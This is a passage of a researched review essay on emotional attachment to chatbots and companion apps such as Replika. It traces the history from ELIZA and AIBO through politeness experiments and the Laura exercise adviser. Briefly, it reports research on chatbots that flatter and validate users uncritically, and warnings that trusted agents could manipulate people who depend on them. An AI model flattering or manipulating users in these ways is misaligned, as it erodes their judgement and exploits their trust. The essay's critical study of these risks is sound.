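# Emotional attachment to chatbots and the rise of commercial companion AI

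## What companion apps are and what attachment to a machine means

A companion app is a commercial product that mainly offers users an ongoing personal relationship with an artificial character. The character may be a friend, a lover, a mentor or an anime-style figure, and users talk to it by text or voice, often daily and sometimes for years. People have formed emotional bonds with computer programs since the 1960s, often with programs that had few features to encourage attachment, whereas companion app companies encourage these bonds and charge for them.

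Replika is one of the older companion apps. Reuters' *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes Travis Butterworth, who was lonely at home after temporarily closing his leathermaking business during the pandemic. On Replika he designed a female avatar named Lily Rose, with pink hair and a face tattoo. The friendship quickly turned into romance and then into erotic role-play. The relationship lasted three years, during which Butterworth marked the two of them as "married" in the app. Reuters reported that users could pay $69.99 a year to make a Replika a romantic partner and get extras such as voice calls. In early February 2023 the company removed erotic role-play, and the app began politely refusing sexual messages. Butterworth said he was grieving and did not know whom he could tell. The company later let users who had signed up before 1 February go back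 to the earlier version, according to TweakTown's *Erotic roleplay AI chatbot users get sexually charged conversations back*.

The grief may not be new, since people confided in a very simple program in 1966 and grew fond of robot dogs around 2000. There is less precedent for a company that charges a yearly fee for the bond, changes the chatbot overnight and then restores the old version for some customers. It is an open question whether commercial companion AI is a new phase in how people relate to machines or an old response at a larger scale.

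### What counts as attachment

In psychology, attachment means something narrower than strong feeling. John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers. Bowlby thought of attachment as a control system, a little like a thermostat (Khan and Blagrove, 2026, *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*). The system tracks whether a protective figure is within reach. When danger, illness, tiredness or the figure's absence pushes the person's sense of security below a certain level, the person acts to restore contact.

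Psychologists recognise an attachment bond by four markers, and De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, looks for each of them among users of companion apps. The first is seeking closeness. In interviews with 14 Replika users, some kept the app open while they worked and others used it at a regular time, at lunch or before bed. The second is distress at separation. Replika users in another study expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology they were asked about, and only the loss of a pet ranked higher. The third is treating the other as a safe haven, somebody to turn to for comfort. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. The fourth is the secure base, a bond that gives a person the confidence to do other things, as when somebody rehearses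 a hard conversation with a chatbot and then has it with a colleague. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for this marker is the most tentative of the four.

Ainsworth distinguished attachments from other affectional bonds. In any affectional bond, a person has a lasting, emotionally important tie to a particular figure whom nobody else could replace, wants contact with that figure, and suffers when parted. The bond is an attachment only if the person also looks to the figure for security and comfort and uses the figure as a base from which to explore. De Freitas holds that ties to companion apps meet these criteria, while Khan and Blagrove find that claims in studies of human–robot ties often go beyond what the study designs can establish.

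Attachment is most often confused with liking. A user can enjoy a chatbot, and even trust it, without turning to it in distress or missing it afterwards. Liking and attachment can also move in opposite directions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which people's sadness at the end of their conversations grew by about two percentage points a week, while the quality of the relationship declined. Sadness at a goodbye is a weak proxy for separation distress, but it is clearly not a measure of how much people like the program.

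Habit is also distinct from attachment. Somebody who opens ChatGPT every morning to plan the day, but would switch to a rival product without regret, has a habit. Even among humans, time spent together is a poor guide to attachment. Khan and Blagrove cite the first long-term study of how infants form attachments, which found that babies did not reliably attach to the person who did most of their routine care.

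A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond, which researchers first described between audiences and media figures. For example, nearly all the fans who mourned the basketball player Kobe Bryant on Reddit were strangers to him. Chatbots fit the idea awkwardly because they respond to what the user has just written. De Freitas therefore classes companions as reciprocal, whereas *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) treats the same ties as parasocial attachments. The disagreement is partly about terminology. One tie can be both parasocial and an attachment, because the first term describes who takes part in a bond and the second describes what the bond does for the person.

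Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Butterworth did this when he said of the altered Lily Rose that "what breaks my heart is that she knows it." People can anthropomorphize a thing without forming a bond with it. Someone might swear at a printer as if it were being stubborn, then replace it without regret. People also seem able to form a bond without fully believing that the machine has human feelings. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant who had feelings for a companion "even knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back."

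Emotional dependence means continuing to rely on a chatbot for emotional needs although doing so brings no benefit or does harm. A user who feels anxious and guilty after most sessions but still goes back every night would be an example. *"Death" of a Chatbot* cites research that found continued use despite distress. Attachment alone is not evidence of dependence, and a bond that works as a secure base should make a person more independent.

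### How a companion app works

Present-day companion apps are built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The model on its own has no particular persona and keeps no record of the user between conversations, so the app supplies both by adding text to the model's input.

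Part of the text that a companion app's model receives is the persona, a written description of the character that the app places before the conversation. Nomi, a competitor of Replika, has users describe the character in a series of free-text boxes. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) walked through five popular apps for *Playing Games with My Heart* and found that each character on Paradot has a job, a home city, an age and a set of likes. The model continues whatever text it receives, so it replies in character.

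Memory works in much the same way. The app saves notes or passages from earlier conversations and gives the model the ones that look relevant along with the user's newest message. If a user mentions on Monday that her sister is having an operation, the app can store that fact and include it in the model's input on Thursday. The model will then quite likely produce a question about the sister, which looks to the user as if somebody remembered.

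Companies add other features to this core. Replika displays its character as an animated figure in a room that the user can decorate. It also keeps a "diary" that, according to Rauh and colleagues, adds to the illusion that the character is active while the app is closed. Other apps offer synthetic voices, video calls or generated pictures. Between sessions, apps send notifications that can take the form of a message from the character. To make money, they may combine a subscription, an in-app currency and advertising. HiWaifu, an app built around anime characters, plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat.

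Several parts therefore produce the character a user knows, and the company can change each of them separately. If it replaces the model or adds a filter, the character will write differently the next day, even if its persona and stored memories stay the same. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, acknowledged such a change after the February 2023 update, when she wrote that for many users the personality they knew had gone.

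### Single companions, character platforms and assistants

Replika users each create one character and keep it. On character platforms such as Character.AI, users publish characters they have written, and others can chat with as many of them as they like. Rauh and colleagues wanted to study apps with a single companion but had to widen their search because most self-described companion apps allowed several characters. This difference matters because attachment, by Ainsworth's criteria, is to one figure whom no other could replace. HiWaifu prompts users who close a chat to start another with a similar character, and someone who does so every evening may not be attached to any of the characters.

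Some people also use general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, for company, though companies sell them for many tasks. These users often add companion features themselves. The people Lee and colleagues studied wrote personas into the custom instructions field and kept "memory documents" about the relationship, some in Google Docs, which they pruned when the files grew too long. None of the 13 people they interviewed had set out to find a romantic partner, and several had started with job applications, work advice or creative writing. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes a similar case, "Vera", a 44-year-old woman from Massachusetts who first used AI for tasks such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was exchanging declarations of love with a customised version of Claude,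 which she told Tait "just kind of happened".

### From ELIZA to the assistants of 2026

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA in 1966. The program picked out keywords from what a person typed and turned them into questions. Weizenbaum did not plan to sell it as a companion. In 1996 the toy maker Bandai released the Tamagotchi, a digital pet on a keyring that "died" if its owner didn't press the buttons to feed and clean it. Sony followed in 1999 with AIBO, a robot dog. Neither the Tamagotchi nor AIBO could hold a meaningful conversation.

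Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a chatbot designed for long, friendly exchanges, in China in 2014. According to De Freitas, it has more than 660 million users. Replika opened to the public in 2017. *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (Rödder, 2026) traces it to 2015, when Kuyda lost her best friend in a car accident and began to code a chatbot meant to replace him. Character.AI appeared in 2022 and grew very fast, but the company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer for the platform, with a bid of over $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories will pass to the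 new owner if the court approves the sale. The hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

Assistants such as ChatGPT became part of this history in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and people who had formed relationships with ChatGPT protested. In October, OpenAI said ChatGPT would support mature content for age-verified adults, but by March 2026 it had abandoned the idea. Lee and colleagues note that this was partly because of concerns about emotional over-attachment and about the power companies hold over intimate conversations.

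### Three things that could be new

Over this history, the systems have become more capable and more numerous, and their providers have changed how they make money. These three changes are easy to confuse.

Capability alone may not explain why people become attached to chatbots. ELIZA could only rearrange what a person had typed, whereas a current model can answer almost anything in a consistent voice and draw on last month's conversation. If capability explained the attachment, people would bond with a general assistant about as readily as with a companion app that runs on a comparable model. One comparison in De Freitas's review suggests that they don't. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship they were asked about. But people who want a companion are the ones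 who download Replika, so the gap may come from the users as much as from the product.

Providers also make money differently now. Bandai and Sony earned most of theirs from the initial sale, so an owner who lost interest after a month had already paid. A subscription business needs users to stay, and one that charges extra for romance has a reason to encourage it. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Reuters that the company put more emphasis on sexual role-play once it saw that this could boost subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex, and said that the app was not built for such conversations. Their dispute is about one company's motives. A broader test would compare products that earn from the relationship with equally capable products that do not, to see whether their designs differ and whether that difference has a visible effect on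 users.

Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. The count does not show how many of them have a sizeable following. Competition might push each company to copy whatever keeps a rival's users talking, or it might give an unhappy user another app to switch to, though a person who has spent three years with one character may not see the others as substitutes.

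## Experiments and field studies before companion apps

Before companies sold subscriptions to AI companions, researchers had observed people responding socially to a typewriter terminal, a text-only tutoring program, an animated exercise adviser and a robot dog. The makers of these systems earned little or nothing extra when a user came back, so the findings give a rough baseline for how people behave toward a machine when no company is trying to keep them using it.

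### ELIZA's rules and the people who confided in it

Joseph Weizenbaum developed ELIZA between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why people demanded privacy to confide in the world's first chatbot*. People typed on a typewriter connected to a shared computer at MIT, and the same typewriter printed the program's replies. The program ran scripts, which were lists of keywords with rules attached. Weizenbaum (1966) mentions scripts in English, Welsh and German in *ELIZA*, and says the largest dictionary had about 50 keywords. The script that made the program famous imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly rephrases a client's statements as questions.

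In one of Weizenbaum's own examples, somebody types "It seems that you hate me." The program scans the sentence from left to right, finds the keyword "you" and tries the templates that belong to it. One template, (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words, matches the sentence and divides it into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The program then applies a reassembly rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), replacing the 3 with the third part, and prints "What makes you think I hate you". The rule doesn't depend on the meaning of "hate" and would have worked just as well with "admire" or a nonsense word.

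Weizenbaum refined the program to make its replies seem more perceptive. He ranked keywords, so that in "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I" and the program could ask who in particular the person was thinking of. He had noticed that people who say "everybody" or "always" usually mean somebody or something specific. If the same template matched twice, the program moved to the next reassembly rule in its list, so it did not immediately repeat itself.

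When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA could reply with a stock remark such as "Please go on". Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword, the program made an extra reply from the sentence and stored it for later. In Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, the user says early on that "my boyfriend made me come here". Many lines later, after talking about her father, she types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend. The connection would seem insightful coming from a therapist, but the program had found no keyword in "Bullies" and printed a stored reply.

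Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient, as do any knowledge and reasoning the patient credits to the other party. Later writers, including Wardrip-Fruin (2008) in *EP 2.2*, use the term "ELIZA effect" for people's tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling based on simple verbal cues.

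The 1966 paper contains very little about how people reacted. Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many there were or how he had tried to convince them. He proposed experiments that would degrade the program step by step to find the point at which people stopped believing in it, but reported none. He saw "a certain danger" in how easily ELIZA kept up an illusion of understanding, because people increasingly based important decisions on computer output and might give it more credit than it deserved. He did not mention affection or dependence.

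The best-known story about ELIZA appears in Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, so she knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum also recalled that people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts when he suggested recording their conversations with the program. Popular retellings often merge the two incidents and have the secretary protest about the recordings. Weizenbaum concluded that even a very short exposure to a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people.

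That conclusion goes well beyond the story, which concerns one woman and a few lines of typing. The man who told it was by then arguing that computers should not take on such roles, and nobody recorded what she thought. Wanting privacy is weak evidence of delusion, since most people would ask a colleague not to read over their shoulder while they wrote in a diary. By the criteria of attachment theory, the story shows at most a moment of confiding, because it gives no sign that she missed the program afterwards or that another listener could not have replaced it.

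Two reactions to ELIZA are easy to confuse. Some of Weizenbaum's subjects insisted that a human was typing the replies, while his secretary knew that nobody was and still treated the exchange as private. Most users of present-day companions also know that no human is replying. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum argued that absolute understanding is impossible even between humans, and that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose. A machine may therefore need very little understanding to make someone feel heard.

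### Social rules in the laboratory

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University began to test such reactions systematically. They would take an established finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and see whether the finding still held. They called the approach "Computers are social actors", or CASA.

Their most famous experiment, which Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers in the way they are to other people. For example, a student will usually give a kinder answer when a teacher asks "How did I do?" than when somebody else asks about the teacher. The design is known in detail because Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment from the original scripts.

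Thirty Stanford undergraduates each worked with a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, such as that 43% of American teenagers kiss on the first date. After each fact, the student indicated how much they already knew about it. The experimenter had said that the computer would choose facts to suit them, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order. The students then took a 12-question test. The computer told all of them that they had answered the same eight questions correctly, and after each question it displayed praise for its own teaching. The praise made it obvious what a polite answer would be. The researchers otherwise kept human touches to a minimum, giving the program no face or voice and having it call itself "this computer" rather than "I".

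Finally, the students rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "friendly", "competent" and "helpful". Ten answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in the next room, and ten on paper. Those who used the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 for those who used the other one. Their answers also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of tact. *Are people polite to computers?*, the full report from 1999, describes two studies of 30 people each, one with a text-based computer and one with a voice. In both, people who answered on the same computer were more positive than those who used another computer or paper.

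The result is striking because the students in Nass's study were experienced computer users who insisted that they would never be polite to a machine, but each group had only ten people. Walking to another room may also break the mood of a session, so politeness is not the only possible explanation for the difference between the groups. The variability result makes politeness the more likely explanation but does not rule out an effect from changing rooms.

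Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work with a computer on a shared task. Some received praise they believed was sincere, some received flattery they knew was unrelated to their work, and some received neutral feedback. The flattered group felt better and thought more of the computer than the neutral group did, and responded much like the group that believed its praise was sincere. In a later study, however, 60 people played a guessing game against a computer, and players showed little appreciation for the flattering version, although it left them calmer.

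Cheng (2025) describes a modern counterpart, in which people are drawn to AI that validates them without question, even though this may erode their judgement. Cheng argues that this preference gives developers an incentive to train models to flatter. Fogg and Nass's computer gave the same flattery however the participant reacted, whereas a model trained on users' approval may adapt its flattery to them.

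Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that participants gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. They worked longer and did better work for the helpful computer, and there were signs that they retaliated against one that had served them badly.

Of all these experiments, Youngme Moon's may come closest to what companion apps do. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) studied how a computer could get people to reveal intimate information. People disclosed more when there was reciprocity, meaning that the computer offered some information about itself before it asked a question. It might mention that users seldom needed its full speed, so that it rarely reached its potential, and then ask about the person's biggest disappointment in life. People also disclosed more when the questions began with harmless matters and gradually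 became intimate. In a second experiment, Moon found that such an exchange could affect how people later behaved as consumers. The paper appeared in a journal of consumer research and discussed the implications for marketing, so the commercial value of a computer that confides in people was already recognized in 2000.

### Why people might respond mindlessly

In 2000, Nass and Moon offered an explanation for why people respond socially to computers, borrowing the idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer. On this view, a few cues are enough to trigger a well-practised social routine, and the person doesn't stop to ask whether it makes sense. Someone who hears "How did I do?" starts to answer politely before considering who is asking. The cues can be words, a voice, turn-taking or a role that humans normally fill, such as teacher.

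Mindlessness can explain how people treat a program like a person while knowing it is a program. The explanation does not depend on anthropomorphism. The students in the politeness experiment did not have to believe that the computer had feelings, and they would have denied it if asked.

Reeves and Nass (1996) opened *The Media Equation* with preschool children who see popcorn on a television screen. When asked what would happen if somebody turned the set upside down, many say the popcorn would spill. Reeves and Nass thought adults make subtler versions of the same mistake. In their account, human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures, and mostly other humans, showed rich social behaviour, so people automatically accept whatever looks social as social, and disbelieving it takes effort. They claimed this applied to everyone, whatever their age or experience.

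Critics objected that the experiments seldom compared a computer with a person directly. As Schechtman describes the method, researchers took a robust finding from social psychology, replaced the human with a computer and showed that the results were similar. Such results can show that people apply some of the same rules to computers, but not that they apply them as strongly. When Schechtman had participants hold a typed conversation with a scripted program, those who thought they were talking to a person in the next room did much more to build a relationship than those who knew it was a program.

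Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) reached a similar result with interviews. Participants worked harder to appease and engage an interviewer they took for a human, and the researchers concluded that the computer "did not merit equivalent social status". So whether people believe they are talking to a human matters a good deal, even when the words are the same. The CASA experiments are best read as evidence that people give computers some social consideration. How much probably depends on the cues and the person.

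### A failed replication

Evelien Heyselaar of Radboud University in the Netherlands repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants, using the original procedure without the paper questionnaire. The average rating was 5.7 both for the 74 people who rated the computer on the same machine and for the 58 who rated it in the next room, and ratings varied about as much in each group. The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect much smaller than the one found in 1994.

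Heyselaar explains the difference by novelty. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was new to them in a way it no longer was by 2022. She notes that experiments have tended to find social responses when the technology was new, as with a talking navigation system in 2005 or a lost robot asking for help in 2016, while studies of a text chatbot in 2003 and of robots in 2021 found none. If she is right, people respond socially to a technology only for a time, and Reeves and Nass were wrong to think that experience makes no difference.

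Another possible explanation is that the original study exaggerated the effect, since a study with ten people per group usually finds a statistically significant difference only when the measured difference happens to be large. Heyselaar also suggests that participants now assume all computers share data through the cloud, in which case they may have been polite on both machines. Her results fit this explanation fairly well, because both groups gave ratings as high as the supposedly polite group in 1994. But she compared Dutch students with American students of an earlier generation, who may have had different standards for a tutoring program. She did not ask participants what they assumed about the cloud, and she tested only politeness.

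*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises a revision of the CASA theory. In this version, people who spend a lot of time with media agents gradually build separate scripts for dealing with them, instead of using the scripts they use with other people. Someone who has talked to chatbots for years may have a settled way of being friendly to them. This would explain why people show no special courtesy to an old desktop tutor, and it allows that they may still respond strongly to machines that behave quite differently.

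If the appeal of companion apps were a novelty effect, users would lose interest as it faded. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people kept talking to a chatbot and rated it lower on intimacy and likability each time. But those ratings were averaged over recruits who were paid or asked to chat, so they are weak evidence about the minority who would have stayed by choice. Travis Butterworth kept his Replika for three years. Politeness also differs from attachment. It appears within the first minutes, if at all, while attachment takes time to form, so a decline in politeness does not imply a decline in attachment.

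### A month with Laura

When Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard built Laura, an animated exercise adviser, almost no one had studied how people interact with a social program beyond a single session. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), they called Laura a relational agent, a program designed to build a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user. They knew that short tests can mislead. They reasoned that Microsoft's paperclip assistant must have done well in early evaluations, yet many people came to loathe it.

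Laura appeared on participants' home computers for about ten minutes a day. She spoke with a synthetic voice, gestured, and changed her facial expression. Participants chose their replies from a menu, because Bickmore had found that software at the time could not understand free conversation well enough. The researchers scripted 30 daily dialogues in advance. A database stored some of what participants said, so Laura could mention on another day, for example, that a participant liked to exercise with a friend.

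The researchers randomly assigned 101 adults to three groups. All of them recorded their activity, wore pedometers and received educational material about walking. The control group got nothing else, while the other two groups also talked to Laura every day about their goals and obstacles. One of these groups used a version of Laura without social skills. The other used a relational version, who made small talk, joked, expressed sympathy when a user felt unwell, used first names and asked when they would meet again. She also appeared closer to the camera. The comparison between these two groups is unusually useful because only the relationship-building differed, while the character, exercise advice and daily routine were the same.

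Bickmore and Picard measured the bond with a questionnaire that psychotherapists use to assess how well they and their clients work together. One part covers how much the two like and trust each other. On a seven-point scale, the relational group scored 4.51 on this part after a week and 4.64 near the end of the month, while the non-relational group scored 4.30 and 4.33. The groups did not clearly differ in whether they agreed with Laura about goals and tasks.

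| Outcome at the end of the month | Relational Laura | Non-relational Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Bond with Laura (1–7, day 27) | 4.64 | 4.33 |
| Liking for Laura (1–7) | 5.21 | 4.61 |
| Wish to continue with Laura (1–4) | 2.52 | 2.04 |
| Chose the sentimental farewell | 69% | 35% |
| Wish to continue with the exercise system as a whole | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| Days per week with over 30 minutes of activity (days 22–30) | 6.22 | 6.25 |

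Perhaps the most telling result was how participants said goodbye. In the last session, they could choose "Bye" or "Take care Laura, I'll miss you", and twice as many chose the sentimental line in the relational group. Two weeks after the programme ended, that group still had a stronger wish to keep working with Laura. Three participants, all from the relational group, pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running.

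These effects are modest. The difference in the bond near the end of the month was about a third of a standard deviation, and Bickmore and Picard used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Under the stricter two-tailed test, the later bond score and the farewell would still have been statistically significant, but the bond after the first week would not. Clicking on a friendly farewell also takes little effort. Someone might do it out of politeness to a character who has been nice for a month, which would be a CASA effect and not a sign of distress at parting.

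All three groups became more active during the month and less active afterwards, and the relational group did no better than the other two. Among the participants who were least active at the start, those who talked to either version of Laura averaged 5.66 days of exercise in the final week, compared with 3.36 in the control group. Daily conversations may therefore have helped sedentary people, but the jokes and sympathy had no detectable additional benefit. At the follow-up, 63% of all participants were no more active than before the study, and the drop was steepest in the relational group. Bickmore and Picard suggest that the study was too small and too short, and that a bond without stronger agreement on goals may not change behaviour.

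In interviews, most participants said they found the scripted character's conversations repetitive at some point, although the researchers had written different dialogue for each day, and a few said that this hurt their motivation. One recalled being extremely motivated at first "because I thought that every response was a new response." A language model removes much of this repetition. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion built on such a model. Its persistence could make them feel pushed, which was a common source of friction.

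Another of Laura's users said, "I don't know if she cared about me", but added that it had worked and that they were happy. Like Weizenbaum's secretary, this person did not need to believe the machine had feelings. Bickmore and Picard saw this as an ethical problem. They warned that agents that earn people's trust over time could give marketers a more powerful way to persuade people than ordinary advertising, and might even come to control people who relied on them for their beliefs and emotions. They also proposed weaning users off an adviser they were about to lose by making their meetings less and less frequent.

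### Tamagotchis, Furbies and AIBO

By the time of the Laura study, companies had sold millions of machines that people cared about. The Tamagotchi needed attention at inconvenient hours. Children mourned Tamagotchis that died, and some posted memorials online. Furby, a furry toy robot from 1998, started out speaking its own language and seemed to learn English from its owner.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, spent years watching and interviewing children with these toys. In *Alone Together* (2011), she describes how they came to see the toys as "alive enough" to be companions. Earlier generations of children had argued over whether computer toys could think or cheat, but children with Tamagotchis and Furbies talked about what the toy needed and how they felt about it. Turkle argues that people become attached to what they nurture, so they can grow fond of a machine that requires care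 even if it isn't clever. She had already observed in 1995, as Bickmore and Picard note, that people seemed comfortable with machines that only appeared to have emotions.

Turkle's method can capture distinctions that a yes-or-no question would miss, such as a child's remark that a toy is alive "for a Furby". It cannot show how common such feelings were or how long they lasted. A child looks after a Tamagotchi but does not turn to it for protection, so by Ainsworth's criteria the bond is closer to caregiving than to attachment. Companion apps can elicit both, as when a user seeks comfort from a character and also worries about leaving it alone.

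AIBO, Sony's robot dog, was more elaborate. Judith Donath's *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* describes how Sony designed it to appear sentient. If its owner held out a hand, it would probably offer a paw, but it might hesitate or do something else, depending on its simulated mood and past experience. Sony also kept its body visibly mechanical, partly so that owners would expect little and be more impressed by its lifelike movements. This is an early example of a company adjusting how alive a machine seems.

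Psychologists at the University of Washington studied how children and adults responded to AIBO, a robot dog that cost about $1,000. In one study, 80 children aged three to five each spent 40 minutes with it. According to the University of Washington's *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons* (2002), the children cuddled and "trained" AIBO much as they would a real dog. Peter Kahn, one of the researchers, said this was not a real, reciprocal relationship, since AIBO needed no food and did not care about the child.

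Adult owners left behind a larger and more natural body of evidence. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, analysed 6,438 posts from online AIBO forums. They coded how participants wrote about the robot:

- 75% referred to it as a piece of technology
- 60% attributed mental states to it, such as wanting or feeling something
- 59% described social rapport with it
- 49% wrote about it as in some way lifelike

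These figures add up to far more than 100%, so many owners must have written about AIBO both as a machine and as a creature with a mind. They seldom wrote that it deserved respect or had rights, or gave it moral standing in other ways, so they could apparently enjoy its company and still feel free to put it away. The University of Washington's *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids best friend* (2002) likewise reported that few participants engaged with AIBO in moral terms.

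That combination bears on an early objection by Sparrow, who argued in *The march of the robot dogs* that it was unethical to give robot pets to lonely older people as company, because most of the benefits depend on the owner mistaking the robot for a real animal. The forum posts suggest that owners did not simply make this mistake. But Sparrow allowed for an unconscious mistake, which is close to what Nass and Moon meant by a mindless response, and forum posts can't show what people believe unconsciously. The participants were also enthusiasts who had spent a lot of money on a robot and then joined a forum about it, so they were hardly typical of lonely people in care homes.

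In a later comparison of forums, about 56% of the language in an AIBO forum was anthropomorphic, compared with 11% in a forum about Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and 2% in one about the iPad. The machine's design may explain part of the difference, but people who want a pet are also more likely to buy AIBO than an iPad, the same self-selection problem as with Replika and ChatGPT. Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009), in *Robotic Pets in Human Lives*, brought together the AIBO forum study, the preschool study and a third study of 72 older children. Having three age groups helps, but all three studies used the same robot, and two relied on a single encounter with it.

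Sony stopped making AIBO in 2006 and ended its repair service in 2014. Former Sony engineers set up a business to repair the robots with parts from others that no longer worked. From 2015, a Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo, held funerals for dozens of the robots at a time, with a priest chanting and the owners' names attached to the robots. Some owners told reporters that they grieved as they would for a family member.

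Distress at a permanent loss is better evidence of attachment than an afternoon of cuddling, and these owners had lived with their AIBOs for many years. But the reporters spoke to people who came to the funerals, and nobody counted the owners who threw their robots away or sold them. Japanese temples also hold ceremonies for worn-out dolls and sewing needles, so a funeral does not by itself show that the owner saw the robot as a person. The episode does show that some people formed lasting ties to a product without a language model, and that they suffered when its maker withdrew support.

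### What nobody was paid to find out

Users formed a stronger bond with Laura but did not exercise more, which was disappointing for a health programme. A company selling Laura by monthly subscription might have been delighted with the same result, and would have had a reason to add more small talk.

Bickmore and Picard had no commercial interest in prolonging users' attachment to Laura, and they switched her off on a date set in advance. Nass's students took part in only one session. Bandai and Sony sold their pets outright, and the Tamagotchi had no internet connection, so Bandai could not use it to learn when children lost interest or to test which beeps brought them back sooner. This changed once companions ran on company servers, as XiaoIce did. Sony moved in the same direction in 2018, when it brought AIBO back and required Japanese buyers to pay for a cloud plan as well as the robot.

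Apart from the two versions of Laura, researchers in the older studies also usually gave people only one machine, so they could not tell which features produced a bond or whether people would have switched to a competing product. Only the AIBO owners had years to become attached.

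## Theories of what commercial companions change

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why people form bonds with chatbots, and these overlap a good deal. Whether a company's financial interest in keeping its users changes the bond depends on why people form it. One way to distinguish the explanations is to imagine that a charity makes an exact copy of Replika and gives it away.

### Old responses to better cues

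The simplest explanation is that people haven't changed and only the social cues have improved. Drawing on the "Computers are social actors" research, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, give two conditions for people to treat a technology as a social actor. It has to give social cues, such as a greeting or a joke, and it has to seem like the source of what it communicates, not a channel for other people. British people spend almost five hours a day on their phones but don't see them as friends, because a phone mostly passes on what other people have said. A recommendation algorithm may predict a user's tastes very well, but most people don't feel close to it either.

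People readily treat a machine as a source. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) describes a 1990s experiment in which people treated two voices from one computer as two individuals, and one voice on two computers as a single individual. A language model with a fixed persona easily meets both conditions. It also responds warmly, which seems to matter a great deal. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people in recent research felt close to a chatbot largely because they felt that it understood and validated them. Laura's sympathy for a user who felt unwell was a scripted form of this understanding and validation.

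In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) use the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for something close to the mindless responses that Nass and Moon described. For example, someone on a glass walkway above a canyon can know it is safe and still feel afraid.

The main difficulty for this explanation is that most of the older experiments lasted a single session. Kirk and colleagues list three common features of close human relationships: each person's actions affect the other, neither person could be replaced without changing the relationship, and past exchanges shape later ones. Nass's tutoring computer had none of these features, but an app that has stored notes about a user's family for a year at least appears to have all three.

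A defender of continuity can answer that memory is just another cue, and that some users told Laura they would miss her even though her database was tiny. This is fair, but it could make the explanation impossible to refute, because any new feature can count as a cue. To be testable, the explanation has to mean that the cues affect attachment and the seller's motives do not. The charity's free copy should then produce the same bonds as Replika in similar users, and removing memory should weaken the bond by about as much in either product.

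### Comfort and the urge to give care

De Freitas thinks companions combine features that no earlier object of attachment combined, so he calls them "hyper attachment" objects and expects them to produce unusually strong attachment. The table below shows his comparison of five kinds of target. A tick means he considers the feature typical of that target, at least in part. "Sentient" means that people perceive an inner life, whether or not there is one.

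| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
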